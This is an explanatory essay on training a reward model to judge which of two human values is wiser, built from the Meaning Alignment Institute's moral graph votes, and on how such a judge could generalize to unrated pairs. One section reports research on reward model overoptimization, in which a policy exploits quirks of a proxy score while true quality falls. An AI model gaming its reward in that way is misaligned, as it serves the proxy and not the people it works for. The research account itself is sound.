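# Generalizing a learned judge of wiser values to comparisons nobody rated

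## How people judged one value wiser than another, and what a reward model is

Moral graph elicitation is a procedure for finding out which human values should guide an AI model's answers. Participants describe in an interview what matters to them in some kind of situation. They then compare pairs of values and say whether one is wiser than the other in that situation. Their answers form a moral graph, a set of written values joined by edges. Each edge records that participants found one value wiser than another in a stated context. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, developed the procedure in 2023 with a grant from OpenAI and tried it on 500 Americans.

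People can compare only a small share of the values they write down. To get an answer for the remaining pairs, someone would have to train a model on the existing votes to predict the missing ones. This model, called a wiser-than judge, would take a context and two values and predict which value people would call wiser. It would be a kind of reward model, a tool AI developers already use to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Most of what researchers know about how learned judges fail comes from those chatbot preferences.

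### From an interview to a values card

The procedure uses the word "value" in a narrow sense. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) starts from the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. For example, someone picking a restaurant in which to reconnect with a dear friend wants a place that is open and that allows some intimacy. Only the intimacy reflects a value, because it matters to her beyond the practical need to get dinner. The paper's final definition of a value is a set of such criteria that a person attends to, that often go together in the same kind of choice, and that the person sees as part of living well.

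On this definition, a single word like "honesty" covers several values. In *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, a talk with almost the same title as the paper, Klingefjord (2024) described one person who practices honesty by noticing how a statement feels in the body, another by watching for words that a listener might take too strongly, and a third by backing up claims with rigorous methods. Each would get a different values card, with a title, a short summary and a list of what to attend to. Klingefjord said that the list is the important part and that his audience could ignore the title and summary, but a model that learns from whole cards would also have the title as input.

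Each participant in the trial chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. In the first, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. In the second, a parent whose 10-year-old sits at his computer and refuses to do his homework asks how to make him behave. In the third, a user asks what weapons the January 6th rioters used. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then asked the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.

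Many people answer such a question with a rule or a slogan, so the chatbot was instructed to ask follow-up questions. It could ask what good thing the rule protects, when the participant had lived by it, or what an admired person would pay attention to. One participant began by saying that abortion is murder. When asked more, the participant recalled being afraid during a pregnancy scare in college and later making a habit of turning to the Bible for guidance. The chatbot summarized this in a card named "Religious Adherence". The participant accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", a condition that does not appear on it. A card is a paraphrase, so it can leave out something the person cared about. Still, 97% of participants reached the point of having a card.

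Software then compared each new card with the existing ones. If a language model classified the new card as the same value as an existing one, the participant saw the existing card and said how well it fitted. When the institute asked participants afterwards, 95% felt that the merged card represented them well. Merging is one reason 500 interviews produced only 85 values.

### What "wiser" means

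By Klingefjord and colleagues' definition, someone considers value A wiser than value B in a context if, once she has learned to choose by A, she no longer needs to choose by B there. They say this may happen because A clarifies what was really important about B, or because A balances B against other things that matter. An example of balancing is a person who has valued plain honesty and learns when to put it ahead of tact and when not to.

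The definition applies to one person in one context and does not require a final theory of what is good. Judging a value wiser is also different from liking it more, since a participant may prefer B and still grant that someone who moved from B to A had learned something. The Meaning Alignment Institute's August 2023 proposal, *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, put the same idea in terms of sufficiency. In it, an edge is a vote that one consideration is more comprehensive than another, so a model may consider the first and ignore the second.

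For many pairs of values, people judge neither wiser. In the parenting scenario, participants judged igniting curiosity wiser than instilling discipline. But they judged neither igniting curiosity nor fostering a healthy family environment wiser than the other, since each matters in its own way and they had no further value for deciding when to follow which. Klingefjord and colleagues call a move between two such values a "shift in focus," in which the person decides that a different good matters but doesn't come to understand the old one better.

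### One pair, from two cards to an edge

The card "Inspiring Discipline" lists examples of discipline that can inspire the user, role models who embody it, strategies for instilling it, and the sense of achievement that disciplined action brings. "Igniting Curiosity" lists moments when the user's eyes light up, signs of genuine curiosity, and opportunities to guide the user towards a passion. The context is "When motivation is an issue", a phrase that a language model wrote based on the scenario.

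This pair came from a language model, not from participants. The model was first prompted to group values that could plausibly be wiser or less wise versions of each other. GPT-4 then answered a series of questions about the two cards. According to its answers, both values aimed at a sense of achievement and personal growth, and it had become clearer that curiosity can drive such growth more powerfully than discipline alone. Its answers also described how items on the discipline card change in light of this. For instance, the role models could now be people who achieved great things because a field fascinated them.

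GPT-4 used these answers to write a short first-person story. The narrator used to believe in discipline, kept to routines and ended up exhausted. A chat with a friend about astronomy then led to hours of eager reading, and the narrator concluded that curiosity is a more enjoyable and lasting way to grow.

The participant read the story next to the two cards and said whether the narrator had become wiser. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 report on the trial, describes this question as a proxy for whether the new value is more comprehensive than the old one. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that the story format makes it more likely, but does not guarantee, that participants mean "wiser" in the defined sense. The example illustrates this, because under the definition the participant should judge whether a person who has learned curiosity still needs discipline,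 but the narrator has already said there was no need for it. The narrator also describes his or her own motivation, while the question behind the scenario came from a parent with a reluctant ten-year-old.

Each participant judged three stories, which the software chose for their closeness to the value the participant had written. The two accounts of the trial differ on how votes became edges. In the 2024 paper, participants could answer yes, no or not sure, and an edge required a majority. In the Meaning Alignment Institute's 2023 account, they could call the move a gain in wisdom, a loss, or a change to an unrelated or parallel concern, or say they were unsure. The institute dropped an edge if a substantial minority saw the gain in the opposite direction or if the votes were scattered widely over the four answers. If six of ten voters called a move a gain and four called it a loss, the majority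 rule would yield an edge and the 2023 rule probably would not. A model trained on the edges would therefore learn something slightly different under each rule.

The institute reported broad agreement that igniting a child's curiosity is wiser than just disciplining the child, and the graph has an edge in that direction.

### How small a share of the pairs people rated

The trial sample was representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation, and the median participant finished in 15 minutes. The trial used three prompts and produced 85 values and 100 edges. Those values form 85 × 84 / 2 = 3,570 possible pairs, so the edges cover at most 2.8% of them. A few more pairs received votes but did not produce an edge.

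That figure does not account for context. One value may be wiser than another when someone is in distress but not when someone only wants information, so each pair needs a separate comparison in each context. With ten contexts there would be 35,700 comparisons, and 100 edges would cover less than 0.3% of them. Many of these comparisons would be pointless. For example, a value about reporting facts on a riot has little to do with a child's homework. But values do apply to some extent outside the scenarios they came from. In another step of the trial, participants chose which cards were wise to apply in their own scenario, and they chose cards from other scenarios about as often as cards from that scenario (38.3% and 38.2% of the times they saw them). The software had already selected cards close to each participant's own value, so this result does not show that every card applies in every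 scenario.

Each edge is based on few votes. Five hundred people with three stories each cast at most 1,500 votes, an average of 15 per edge even if none went to pairs that failed.

Disagreement was rare among the pairs that people did rate, though the two accounts count it differently:

| | October 2023 report | 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 71 candidates with enough votes | 100 in the final graph |
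| Conflict | 2 dropped as contested | one small cycle, its edges ignored |

A cycle is a loop in which, for example, A is judged wiser than B, B wiser than C, and C wiser than A. Both documents describe the trial with 500 Americans, but neither explains the difference between the 71 and the 100. The different rules for making an edge may explain part of it. By either count, the votes are largely consistent with one another.

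This result does not reliably predict agreement on the unrated pairs. A language model selected the rated pairs because one value already looked like an improved version of the other, and GPT-4 then wrote a story to make the improvement plausible. The other 97% include all the pairs with no obvious story of this kind. Agreement might be much lower there, and "neither" might often be the right answer. A judge trained on the 100 edges is therefore trained on the comparisons where a gain in wisdom was easiest to see.

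### What a reward model is

Chatbot developers faced a similar shortage of human judgments some years earlier. They wanted their models to give good answers, but they had no formula for a good answer, and no staff could read everything a model writes during training. Their solution is to collect a limited number of comparisons, in which people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out that this is often easier and more reliable than giving each answer a mark. The developers then train a model, called the reward model, to predict the picks.

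Engineers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. In the standard design, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), they replace the final part of the model, which produces words, with a layer that produces a single number. They then train the model on pairs of answers, adjusting it to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a project on training models to reason, built its reward model this way from a language model with 72 billion parameters. A single pass through the human comparisons gave the best results, and longer training did not help.

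A trained reward model scores any answer to any prompt, even if no person has ever judged anything similar. People build reward models for this reason, but it also makes their errors hard to notice, because a score doesn't show whether the case resembles any that people have judged.

A reward model's scores measure relative quality, not quality on an absolute scale. Training uses only the gap between two scores, which a standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns into the probability that people prefer one answer to the other. Adding 100 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey from the standpoint of statistics, concludes that one should interpret a reward model only through the comparisons and rankings it implies. A high score for the value "Igniting Curiosity" would therefore place it above other cards in a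 context, but it would not show that the value is wise, because all the cards in the comparison might be poor.

Developers use the scores to train a second model, the policy. In each of many rounds, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm changes the policy to produce more of what scored well. Developers can also leave the policy as it is, have it write several answers to each prompt, and keep the one with the highest score. Either way, the reward model's scores replace human judgments of the answers.

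### Why the score is only a proxy

The learned judge's score is called the proxy score, and the score by the standard it is meant to track is called the gold score. The two can differ because the reward model predicts the raters imperfectly and because the raters themselves may miss what matters.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early study of the method, reports how often the researchers agreed with the labelers they hired to choose the best of four texts. They agreed on 38% of choices when the task was to judge sentiment and 46% when it was to judge summaries. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, and random guessing would give 25%. A reward model that matched these labelers perfectly would still have disagreed with the researchers more often than not. The researchers warned that a good result with the same labelers shows only that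 the model has fitted those people's judgments, and that training rewards the policy for exploiting quirks in the labeling.

Researchers need thousands of gold scores to study the gap between the two scores, and human raters are too slow and expensive to supply them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports experiments that used one fixed reward model in place of human annotators to supply the gold score. The researchers trained other reward models as proxies for it, optimized a policy against a proxy, and tracked both scores. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score first rises and then declines as the policy moves away from its starting point, a pattern called overoptimization.

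### From preferred answers to wiser values

The same method could in principle work on a moral graph. The context would replace the prompt, two values cards would replace the two answers, and the label would be "wiser" instead of "preferred". The Meaning Alignment Institute suggested something close to this in its October 2023 report, in which models could try to predict parts of the graph they have not seen, to check whether they match human performance. The institute's later software project, *Wise AI*, already includes a command that automatically evaluates which of two responses to a moral situation is wiser, though it does not compare values.

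Generalizing from rated comparisons to unrated ones is likely to be harder than it looks. The moral graph elicitation trial could have produced at most 1,500 votes, while one series of the overoptimization experiments used a fixed training set of 90,000 comparisons. A scoring model also puts every card on one scale. Unless its builders gave it some way to abstain, it would rank "Igniting Curiosity" above or below a healthy family environment, even though participants found neither value wiser than the other.

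It is also harder to get a gold score for values than for chatbot answers. If a developer doubts a reward model's prediction about a chatbot answer, she can ask more people which answer they prefer, and their preference is what the model was built to predict. She can also ask more people about an unrated pair of values, using a new story. But the institute treats a vote on a story as a proxy for the judgment that one value is more comprehensive, so a judge that predicts those votes would be a proxy for a proxy. The remaining question is how far anyone can trust its answers on the other 97% of pairs, and on values that nobody has written yet.

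## Ways to turn the judgments into a judge

Members of the Meaning Alignment Institute have proposed three ways to train a reward model with a moral graph. In all three, the reward model scores a chatbot's answer to a user. A wiser-than judge would instead score two values in a context, so it needs its own design.

| Design | What the model scores | What settles which value is wiser |
|---|---|---|
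| Reward model of 2023 | An answer to a prompt | People's votes, followed up a chain as far as a setting allows |
| Rating adherence, 2024 | How well an answer follows one chosen value | A ranking calculated from the votes |
| Ordering answers, 2024 | An answer to a prompt | The same ranking, which supplies the training labels |
| Wiser-than judge | Two values in a context | The trained model's prediction |

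### Scoring answers by the wisest value

The institute's August 2023 proposal, published before the trial, divides the reward model's work into three steps. The model first selects the part of the moral graph that concerns prompts morally similar to the one it was given. For a question about a child who won't practise the piano, for example, it might select the votes on the homework scenario. It then combines those votes into a short list of the wisest values. Finally, it estimates how well a chatbot's answer carries out those values. To train this last step, developers could ask users to rank answers by how well they follow a given value, or have a language model criticize its own answers.

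The Meaning Alignment Institute suspected that existing models already judge moral similarity well, and saw the combining step as the only significant difficulty. But an error in judging similarity would carry through the rest of the system. If the system mistook a frightened parent's message for a question about motivation, it would reward answers for following the wrong value.

The combining step has a setting called h, which fixes how far up a chain of wiser values the system goes. In the proposal's example, Alice votes that Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty votes that Carla's value is wiser than hers. A cautious setting counts Alice's vote only for Betty's value, while a bolder one also counts Alice as a supporter of Carla's value, on the grounds that Alice trusts Betty in this area and Betty ought to know. The proposal gives no formula for h, but one can think of it as the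 number of steps the system may take beyond a person's own vote.

With the bolder setting, the system answers a comparison nobody rated, since Alice never compared her value with Carla's. The institute hoped to find a setting that made the chatbot wiser than most users would expect, but whose results still seemed grounded in what they had contributed. A bolder setting relies more on inference and less on what people said, and the institute acknowledged that the public might not accept this.

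The argument about Betty is weaker for the trial that followed. Participants in that trial judged stories that were close to their own value but did not have to include it, so the vote linking Betty's value to Carla's could have come from someone who had written neither. The system would then have treated Alice's endorsement of a value as trust in a stranger's judgment.

### Two options from 2024

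Klingefjord and colleagues later outlined two other designs. In one, the system identifies the moral context of a conversation and retrieves the highest-ranking value for it. Human annotators or a language model then rate how well several possible answers follow that value. The system repeats this at each turn because the context can change. For example, someone who starts with a difficult question may begin to panic, and a different value may then apply.

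They illustrated retrieval with GPT-4, without further training. One of them wrote to it as a parent whose son did not want to take his prescribed Ritalin. At each turn, GPT-4 briefly described the context, and the system matched that description with the contexts on the graph's edges. GPT-4 then reasoned about which items on the retrieved card applied and wrote a reply. The example shows that a model can use a card from the graph in a new conversation, but it doesn't test whether the card was the wisest one available.

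Rating adherence is easier than judging wisdom. An annotator who has the "Igniting Curiosity" card can check whether an answer looks for signs that the child is genuinely interested, without deciding whether curiosity is wiser than discipline. Because these ratings don't compare values, a reward model trained on them would learn nothing about which value is wiser. It would also be useless for values missing from the graph.

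The other option is to train the reward model on the order of the values. For each prompt, a language model writes one answer for every value that applies in the context. The developers then label each pair of answers by the order of the two values in the graph, so an answer based on curiosity beats one based on discipline. Ten applicable values would give ten answers and 45 labelled pairs, even if participants had rated only a few of the pairs of values. The ranking would supply the rest of the labels, and the reward model would learn them as if people had given them.

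This design comes closest to a wiser-than judge. A developer could compare two values by having a language model write an answer based on each and seeing which answer scores higher. The result would depend on the writing as well as the values, so a dull answer based on a wise value might lose to a lively one based on a less wise value. Klingefjord and colleagues say both options need more work to establish whether they are viable.

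### A score for each value

A wiser-than judge avoids this detour by reading the cards themselves. The standard way to build one would be to train a language model to give each value a score in each context, written s(value, context). The Bradley-Terry model turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A is wiser than B in context c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A, c) − s(B, c))))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 0.69 gives 67% (odds of 2 to 1), and a gap of 1.39 gives 80% (odds of 4 to 1). Because each score depends on the context, the order of two values can change between contexts.

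Training starts from the votes. For each vote, the training program calculates a penalty, called the loss:

loss = −ln P(the value the voter called wiser)

The loss is 0.11 if the judge gave the voter's choice a probability of 90%, and 2.30 if it gave 10%. The program adjusts the model to reduce the total loss over all votes. If 12 of 15 voters call curiosity wiser than discipline, the average loss is lowest, at 0.50, when the judge gives curiosity a probability of 80%. At 95%, the average loss would be 0.64, because the three dissenting votes would add more loss than the other twelve would remove.

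If developers train on the finished edges instead of the votes, they lose this restraint. An edge records only that a pair passed the threshold, so a 12 to 3 result looks the same as a unanimous one. The loss on an edge keeps falling as the two scores move apart, so the judge becomes increasingly certain unless developers stop training or penalize large scores.

The votes are also hard to use because the formula requires a winner each time. In the 2024 version of the question, a participant who answers "no" denies that the narrator became wiser, but may think either that the narrator became less wise or that neither value is wiser. A developer who counts every "no" as a vote in the opposite direction would train the judge on something participants did not say. The four answers in the institute's 2023 account avoid this problem because they separate a loss of wisdom from a change of concern.

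### An example with four values

Suppose there are four values in the context "When motivation is an issue". Three come from the trial: igniting curiosity, inspiring discipline, and fostering a healthy family environment. The fourth, keeping order, is invented for this example, as are all the votes. Fifteen people rate each of three pairs, and each person chooses one of the two values.

Only gaps between scores count, so one score can be set to zero. With keeping order at 0, the scores that best fit the votes are 0.69 for discipline, 1.39 for family environment and 2.08 for curiosity. These scores also give probabilities for the three pairs that nobody rated:

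| Pair | Votes for the first value | Gap in scores | Judge's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity over discipline | 12 of 15 | 1.39 | 80% |
| Discipline over order | 10 of 15 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Family over order | 12 of 15 | 1.39 | 80% |
| Curiosity over order | none | 2.08 | 89% |
| Family over discipline | none | 0.69 | 67% |
| Curiosity over family | none | 0.69 | 67% |

The judge assigns its highest odds to curiosity over order, a pair with no votes. The formula multiplies the odds along a chain, so 4 to 1 for curiosity over discipline and 2 to 1 for discipline over order become 8 to 1 for curiosity over order. This may be reasonable if the gains in wisdom add together.

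The last row is harder to defend, because the judge favours curiosity over family environment by 2 to 1, whereas the real participants found neither wiser. No vote in the example is about this pair, so the result comes entirely from how each value did against other values. Such a pair may not have a correct answer.

A simple table of scores could not have filled in even this much of the real graph. Linking 85 values in one context takes at least 84 rated pairs, so linking them in each of ten contexts would take at least 840, and the trial had only 100 edges. In most contexts the values would therefore fall into separate groups, and the votes would not determine how one group's scores compare with another's.

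A language model avoids this gap by calculating the score from the words on the card. But the votes account for only a small part of its behaviour, since many ways of scoring the text would fit 100 edges equally well. What the model learned before it was given any votes largely determines which one it uses.

### What a single scale assumes

A judge that gives each value a single score assumes that wisdom is transitive, so if A is wiser than B and B is wiser than C, then A must be wiser than C. The Bradley-Terry model also makes a stronger assumption, that the vote shares for the first two comparisons determine the share for the third. If 80% of voters favour A over B and 80% favour B over C, the model predicts that 94% will favour A over C. If 80% also favour C over D, it predicts that 98% will favour A over D.

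A wiser value is defined as one that makes the other unnecessary, which gives some reason to expect transitivity within one person. If A preserves everything important in B, and B preserves everything important in C, then A should make C unnecessary. But small omissions at each step could add up, so that the value at the top of a long chain no longer makes the one at the bottom unnecessary.

Klingefjord and colleagues say they assume some transitivity. They say it seems to hold for at least one step, and that more research is needed beyond that. Their evidence comes from a question at the end of the trial. They showed participants their own value next to two neighbours in the graph, one that others had voted wiser and one voted less wise. Of those asked, 89% agreed that their value was in a fair position.

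An appendix to the same paper describes the result differently, saying that 89% of people with a less wise value endorsed the winning value over their own, which is a stronger claim than agreement that a position between two neighbours is fair. In neither version do participants compare the two outer values directly, as a test of transitivity would require. Participants also knew, when they judged the neighbours, that other people had already voted on them.

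Even if the 89% did measure agreement with a single step upward, it would not support the Bradley-Terry model's growing certainty over longer chains. If each step independently kept 89% of people, 79% would accept two steps and about half would accept six, where Bradley-Terry would predict near-certain agreement. The steps may well not be independent, but the gap shows how much the result depends on an untested assumption about how steps combine.

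A developer could test this cheaply by taking existing chains from the graph, having GPT-4 write a story for each that leads from the bottom value to the top one, and asking new participants to vote on the stories. If their agreement fell as the chains got longer, she would know how high to set h and how far to trust the scores.

### PageRank and "Informed Autonomy"

To find the winning values in each context, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages. A page ranks highly if many pages link to it, and a link from a highly ranked page counts for more. In a moral graph, an edge from a less wise value to a wiser one takes the place of a link.

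The calculation works like a walk through the graph. At each step, the walker usually follows an edge to a wiser value, and otherwise jumps to a value chosen at random. A value's rank is the share of time the walker spends there. In the example with four values, suppose every edge counts equally and the walker jumps 15% of the time, but always jumps from a value with no edge leading upward. It then spends 36% of its time at curiosity, 24% each at discipline and family environment, and 16% at order.

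These shares are not probabilities that one value is wiser than another. PageRank ranks discipline and family environment equally because each has one edge leading to it from order, while Bradley-Terry ranks family environment higher because it won by a wider margin. If family environment beat five more values like order by the same 12 to 3, its PageRank would rise but its Bradley-Terry score would not change. A PageRank score therefore partly reflects which pairs the language model turned into stories.

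Klingefjord and colleagues prefer PageRank to counting votes because it can bring out values that few people would think of themselves. They compare it to finding a candidate for an unusual job by asking everyone to name the best person they know, then asking those people the same question. To look for this effect, they treated relevant life experience as a sign of expertise. They used a language model to search the chats on the abortion scenario for participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. The 60 chats it found had produced 20 distinct values, of which the most common was "Informed Autonomy", in 22% of the chats.

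They then tracked this value's rank as the process took in more edges from more participants. It climbed to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly when ranked by number of direct votes. They describe this as some evidence that the process surfaces expertise as more people take part.

However, this is only one value in one scenario, and they chose it because experienced participants had often written it. They don't compare its rise with that of values common among participants without such experience. The result does show that following chains can change which value wins, so a judge trained on PageRank positions would give different answers from one trained on each card's popularity, even though both learned from the same participants.

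### What happens to a cycle

Suppose that 80% of voters call A wiser than B, 80% call B wiser than C, and 80% call C wiser than A. No set of scores can reproduce these votes. The best fit gives all three values the same score, so the judge predicts 50% for each pair, just as it would if voters had no opinion about any of the pairs.

In an uneven cycle, the judge can contradict the majority on a pair that people rated. If the majority for C over A is only 60% and the other two stay at 80%, the best-fitting scores favour A over C by 63% to 37%, because they also have to fit the other two pairs. On those pairs, the judge agrees with the majority but gives 57% where the voters gave 80%.

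Combined preferences can form a cycle even when each voter is consistent. Suppose there are three groups of five voters. The first group ranks the values A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Ten of the 15 voters then prefer A to B, ten prefer B to C, and ten prefer C to A.

The Meaning Alignment Institute interprets cycles differently. It expected them where groups vote to protect their interests instead of asking what is wise, and it proposed removing the edges involved and erasing related votes. Klingefjord and colleagues likewise suggest handling such questions by another method, such as ordinary voting or separate models for different groups. They left out the one small cycle in the trial, as well as conflicts that no further value could resolve, which they say happened about 4% of the time.

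Leaving out disputed pairs may be sensible for a published graph, which can simply have no edge between those values. But a judge trained without those pairs will still score both values, using whatever it learned from the other pairs. The developers would have removed the only evidence that the pair was disputed, so the judge might give a confident answer.

Some preference models allow cycles. One such model gives each value two numbers, x and y, instead of a single score, and replaces the gap between scores with x(A)·y(B) − x(B)·y(A). Swapping the two values reverses the sign, so the probabilities for the two directions still add up to 100%. If three values lie at equal distances around a circle, the model can exactly reproduce a cycle in which each value beats the next by 80% to 20%.

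The drawback is that the model can infer less about unrated pairs. Suppose people have rated only A against B and B against C, and 80% preferred the first value each time. If the three values lie 120 degrees apart on the circle, the model predicts that 80% would prefer C to A. If they lie 60 degrees apart on the same circle, it predicts that 80% would prefer A to C. Both arrangements fit the votes perfectly. A single scale can fill in the missing pair because it assumes that the values fall in one order, but that assumption also makes it unreliable on cycles.

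A language model that reads both cards together and gives a probability directly also has this freedom. It has to compare A and C from the text of the cards, with no guarantee that its answer agrees with its answers about B. A developer could at least detect its inconsistencies by asking it about many sets of three values and counting how often its answers form a cycle. This check wouldn't work with a single scale, which never produces cycles.

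Few pairs in the trial were contested, so a single scale would probably fit the rated pairs well, but cycles may be more common among the unrated pairs.

### What the institute built

In their 2024 paper, Klingefjord and colleagues wrote that they were fine-tuning a model on a new and larger moral graph. In a grant proposal for the project, the Meaning Alignment Institute planned to generate synthetic data based on theories of moral learning, train an open model on it and have crowd workers evaluate the result. A main risk, according to the proposal, was that a moral graph might need to be bigger than expected to improve on existing methods. In an undated project list, the institute describes the graph for this work as synthetic, meaning that a language model would generate it and not participants.

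In 2024, the Meaning Alignment Institute released WiseLLama-8B, a version of Meta's LLaMa-3.1-8B-Instruct. According to its model card, the training data were synthetic conversations. The developers gathered and generated questions that were harmful, emotionally heavy or exploratory. For each question, a language model reasoned about the user's situation and what would be worth attending to, then used that reasoning to write an answer. WiseLLama-8B learned to produce such answers and to mark which parts a particular consideration had inspired.

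The training had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimization, it learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. This second method also uses the Bradley-Terry formula. It scores an answer by dividing the trained model's probability of writing it by the starting model's, taking the logarithm, and multiplying by a constant. WiseLLama-8B therefore contains an implicit judge of answers, but its training did not use the trial participants' votes on which value was wiser.

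The institute had 78 crowd workers evaluate responses to questions the model had not seen in training. It reported that the model was less prone to lecture users about morality and that the workers found its answers more interesting and novel, but it did not consider these findings conclusive. Because the evaluation concerned how people liked the answers, it does not show whether the model can pick the wiser of two values.

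There is little sign that the work has moved towards such a judge since then. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) present moral graph elicitation as a leading example of thick models of value (structured descriptions of what people care about and why). They say the winning values could help generate or select a chatbot's responses, but add in a note that this step is not part of the procedure. They report no trained judge of value pairs, and in a comparison of approaches they describe thick models of value as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations.

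The institute also lists a project, not yet funded, to build AI systems that would evaluate the moral reasoning of stronger ones, including new values the stronger systems propose. As of October 2026, searches turn up no published wiser-than judge tested on unrated pairs.

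## What would make an answer to an unrated comparison correct

To test a wiser-than judge on pairs nobody rated, a developer needs correct answers to compare with its predictions. She could count an answer as correct if it matches how people would vote, or how they would vote after living by both values. She could also hold that one value is wiser whatever anyone votes, or that some pairs have no wiser value. The correct answer for a pair can depend on which standard she uses, and some standards are harder to apply to certain kinds of comparison.

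### Four kinds of unrated comparison

The simplest unrated comparison is between two values that people have already rated against others. In the abortion scenario, "Faith-Anchored Personal Growth" won among the religious values, and "Informed Autonomy" reached the top of the PageRank ranking. Suppose no participant compared the two. The judge would have to infer which is wiser from how each did against other values.

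Another kind of unrated comparison involves a new value in a familiar context. Suppose a father writes a card about noticing what his child is avoiding, such as the embarrassment of failing at maths. People have voted on other cards in the context "When motivation is an issue", but not on this one. The judge has to assess the new card by whatever made the others win or lose.

A familiar value can also appear in a new context. Participants found igniting curiosity wiser than inspiring discipline when motivation was an issue. The judge might have to compare the same two values for a child with diabetes who needs insulin every day. Participants chose curiosity in a story about enjoyable, lasting growth, but this child needs insulin even when uninterested. The judge has to apply the reason for the earlier votes and detect where it no longer holds, although an edge records only the winner and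 the context. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that some contexts may be too unusual for any existing value to apply. They also note that the best value for a human therapist may not be the best one for an AI model in that role.

Finally, an AI might write a value that no rater has lived by. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that a chatbot can be in conversation with hundreds of millions of people, a situation no human has faced. An AI might propose that such a chatbot consider whether giving the same advice to everyone who asks would make their lives too similar. Raters could read this card and approve of it, but none of them has had to make choices by it. The judge would have to generalize from judgments about values people have lived by to a value that nobody has.

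### The vote the same people would have given

The most practical standard is how the same raters would have voted if shown the pair. The judge learns from such votes, and a developer can check its predictions by collecting more. There is also a political argument for this standard, based on Klingefjord and colleagues' aim that the people affected by a model should recognize and endorse the values behind it. If a judge overruled the raters' likely vote in favor of an answer it rated wiser, its builders would need some other authority for that answer.

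However, the likely vote depends on which story the developer shows voters. Participants in the trial voted on stories written by GPT-4, and Klingefjord and colleagues say more work is needed to learn how far a convincing story can sway people. If one story about a pair persuaded 70% of voters and another persuaded 45%, there would be no single vote for the judge to predict. The developer would have to choose a story or average the results over many.

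The main objection is that the definition of "wiser" concerns how a person would choose after learning a value, while the vote concerns a fictional person in a story. Suppose a mother reads the story about astronomy and votes that the narrator became wiser. She later learns to spark her own son's curiosity. This works for science but not for spelling, where she still relies on discipline. By the definition, curiosity is not wiser than discipline for her in this context, even though she voted that it was. She understood the story correctly, but she still needs discipline and the narrator no longer did.

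For another parent, curiosity might replace discipline completely. For a whole population, the definition can therefore give at most the share of people for whom one value would replace the other. A vote share of 80% doesn't measure this, because the voters are all judging the same narrator.

Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that real accounts of change, taken from users' conversations, might one day replace the generated stories. Voters would then be judging real experiences, though still other people's.

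### The vote after living by both values

A developer could instead count only the votes people would give after living by both values. This comes much closer to the definition. The mother would vote after finding out that she still needed discipline for spelling. John Stuart Mill defended "higher" pleasures in a similar way, relying on the preferences of people he called the only competent judges.

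Taylor, in *Explanation and Practical Reason*, calls this defence incoherent because it rests on what the judges happen to prefer. Wanting something, he argues, does not make it a moral goal, even if we can't help wanting it. If he were hopelessly addicted to smoking, it would not follow that he ought to smoke. Similarly, a parent who has enforced routines for ten years may prefer discipline because she is used to it rather than because she has learned that it is wiser.

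It is also unclear what living by both values would involve. Someone can't adopt a religious faith for a year as an experiment and then try the alternative unaffected by that year. The vote may depend on which value the person tries first and how long they live by each. Edelman and colleagues raise a similar problem for theories that correct people's preferences to what they would be with full information. Someone must decide what counts as full information, and the preferences themselves can't settle this. A developer who imagines fully experienced voters would likewise have to decide what counts as full experience.

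She could not observe these votes for most pairs and would have to rely on the judge's guess. Klingefjord and colleagues wanted to avoid such guesses. They contrast their method with coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be. They object that such approaches treat people as black boxes and train models on reward functions that nobody can inspect. A judge that predicts how people would vote after years of experience would make a similar guess on a smaller scale.

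### A gain that does not depend on votes

Votes of either kind can be wrong if there are facts about which values are wiser. Taylor discusses a man who was tortured and executed in the mid-18th century for trying to kill the king of France. He was condemned as a parricide because the king counted as the father of his people. The spectators might well have voted that the punishment was wise, while most people today would be horrified. If votes settle what is wise, this difference is only a change of opinion.

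Taylor argues that people had reasons for the change. People in the 18th century also thought pain was bad, but they believed that a terrible crime upset the order of the universe and that a terrible punishment helped to restore it. Once people had good reason to give up that belief, they also had reason to give more weight to suffering. Edelman and colleagues say something similar about the rejection of slavery, which looks arbitrary if one records only what people preferred before and after.

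His broader proposal is to decide between two positions by asking whether the transition from one to the other is a gain in understanding, which he calls an "epistemic gain". A move can be a gain because the new position explains why the old one kept failing. Aristotelian physicists believed that nothing moves without a mover, so they could not say what kept a cannonball going after it left the cannon. The theory of inertia removed the problem and explained why they had been unable to solve it. A move can also be a gain because the old position cannot explain the success of the new one. Older science, for example, gave no reason to expect the control over nature that modern science brought.

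In everyday life, Taylor says, people more often recognize a change as a gain because the change itself removes an error. He describes a boy named Pete who screams at his parents and bullies his younger siblings. Pete has a confused feeling that he is owed more as the eldest child. Once he puts this belief into words, he can no longer accept it, and his behaviour changes. Pete is confident that he has grown because he knows which mistake he has corrected.

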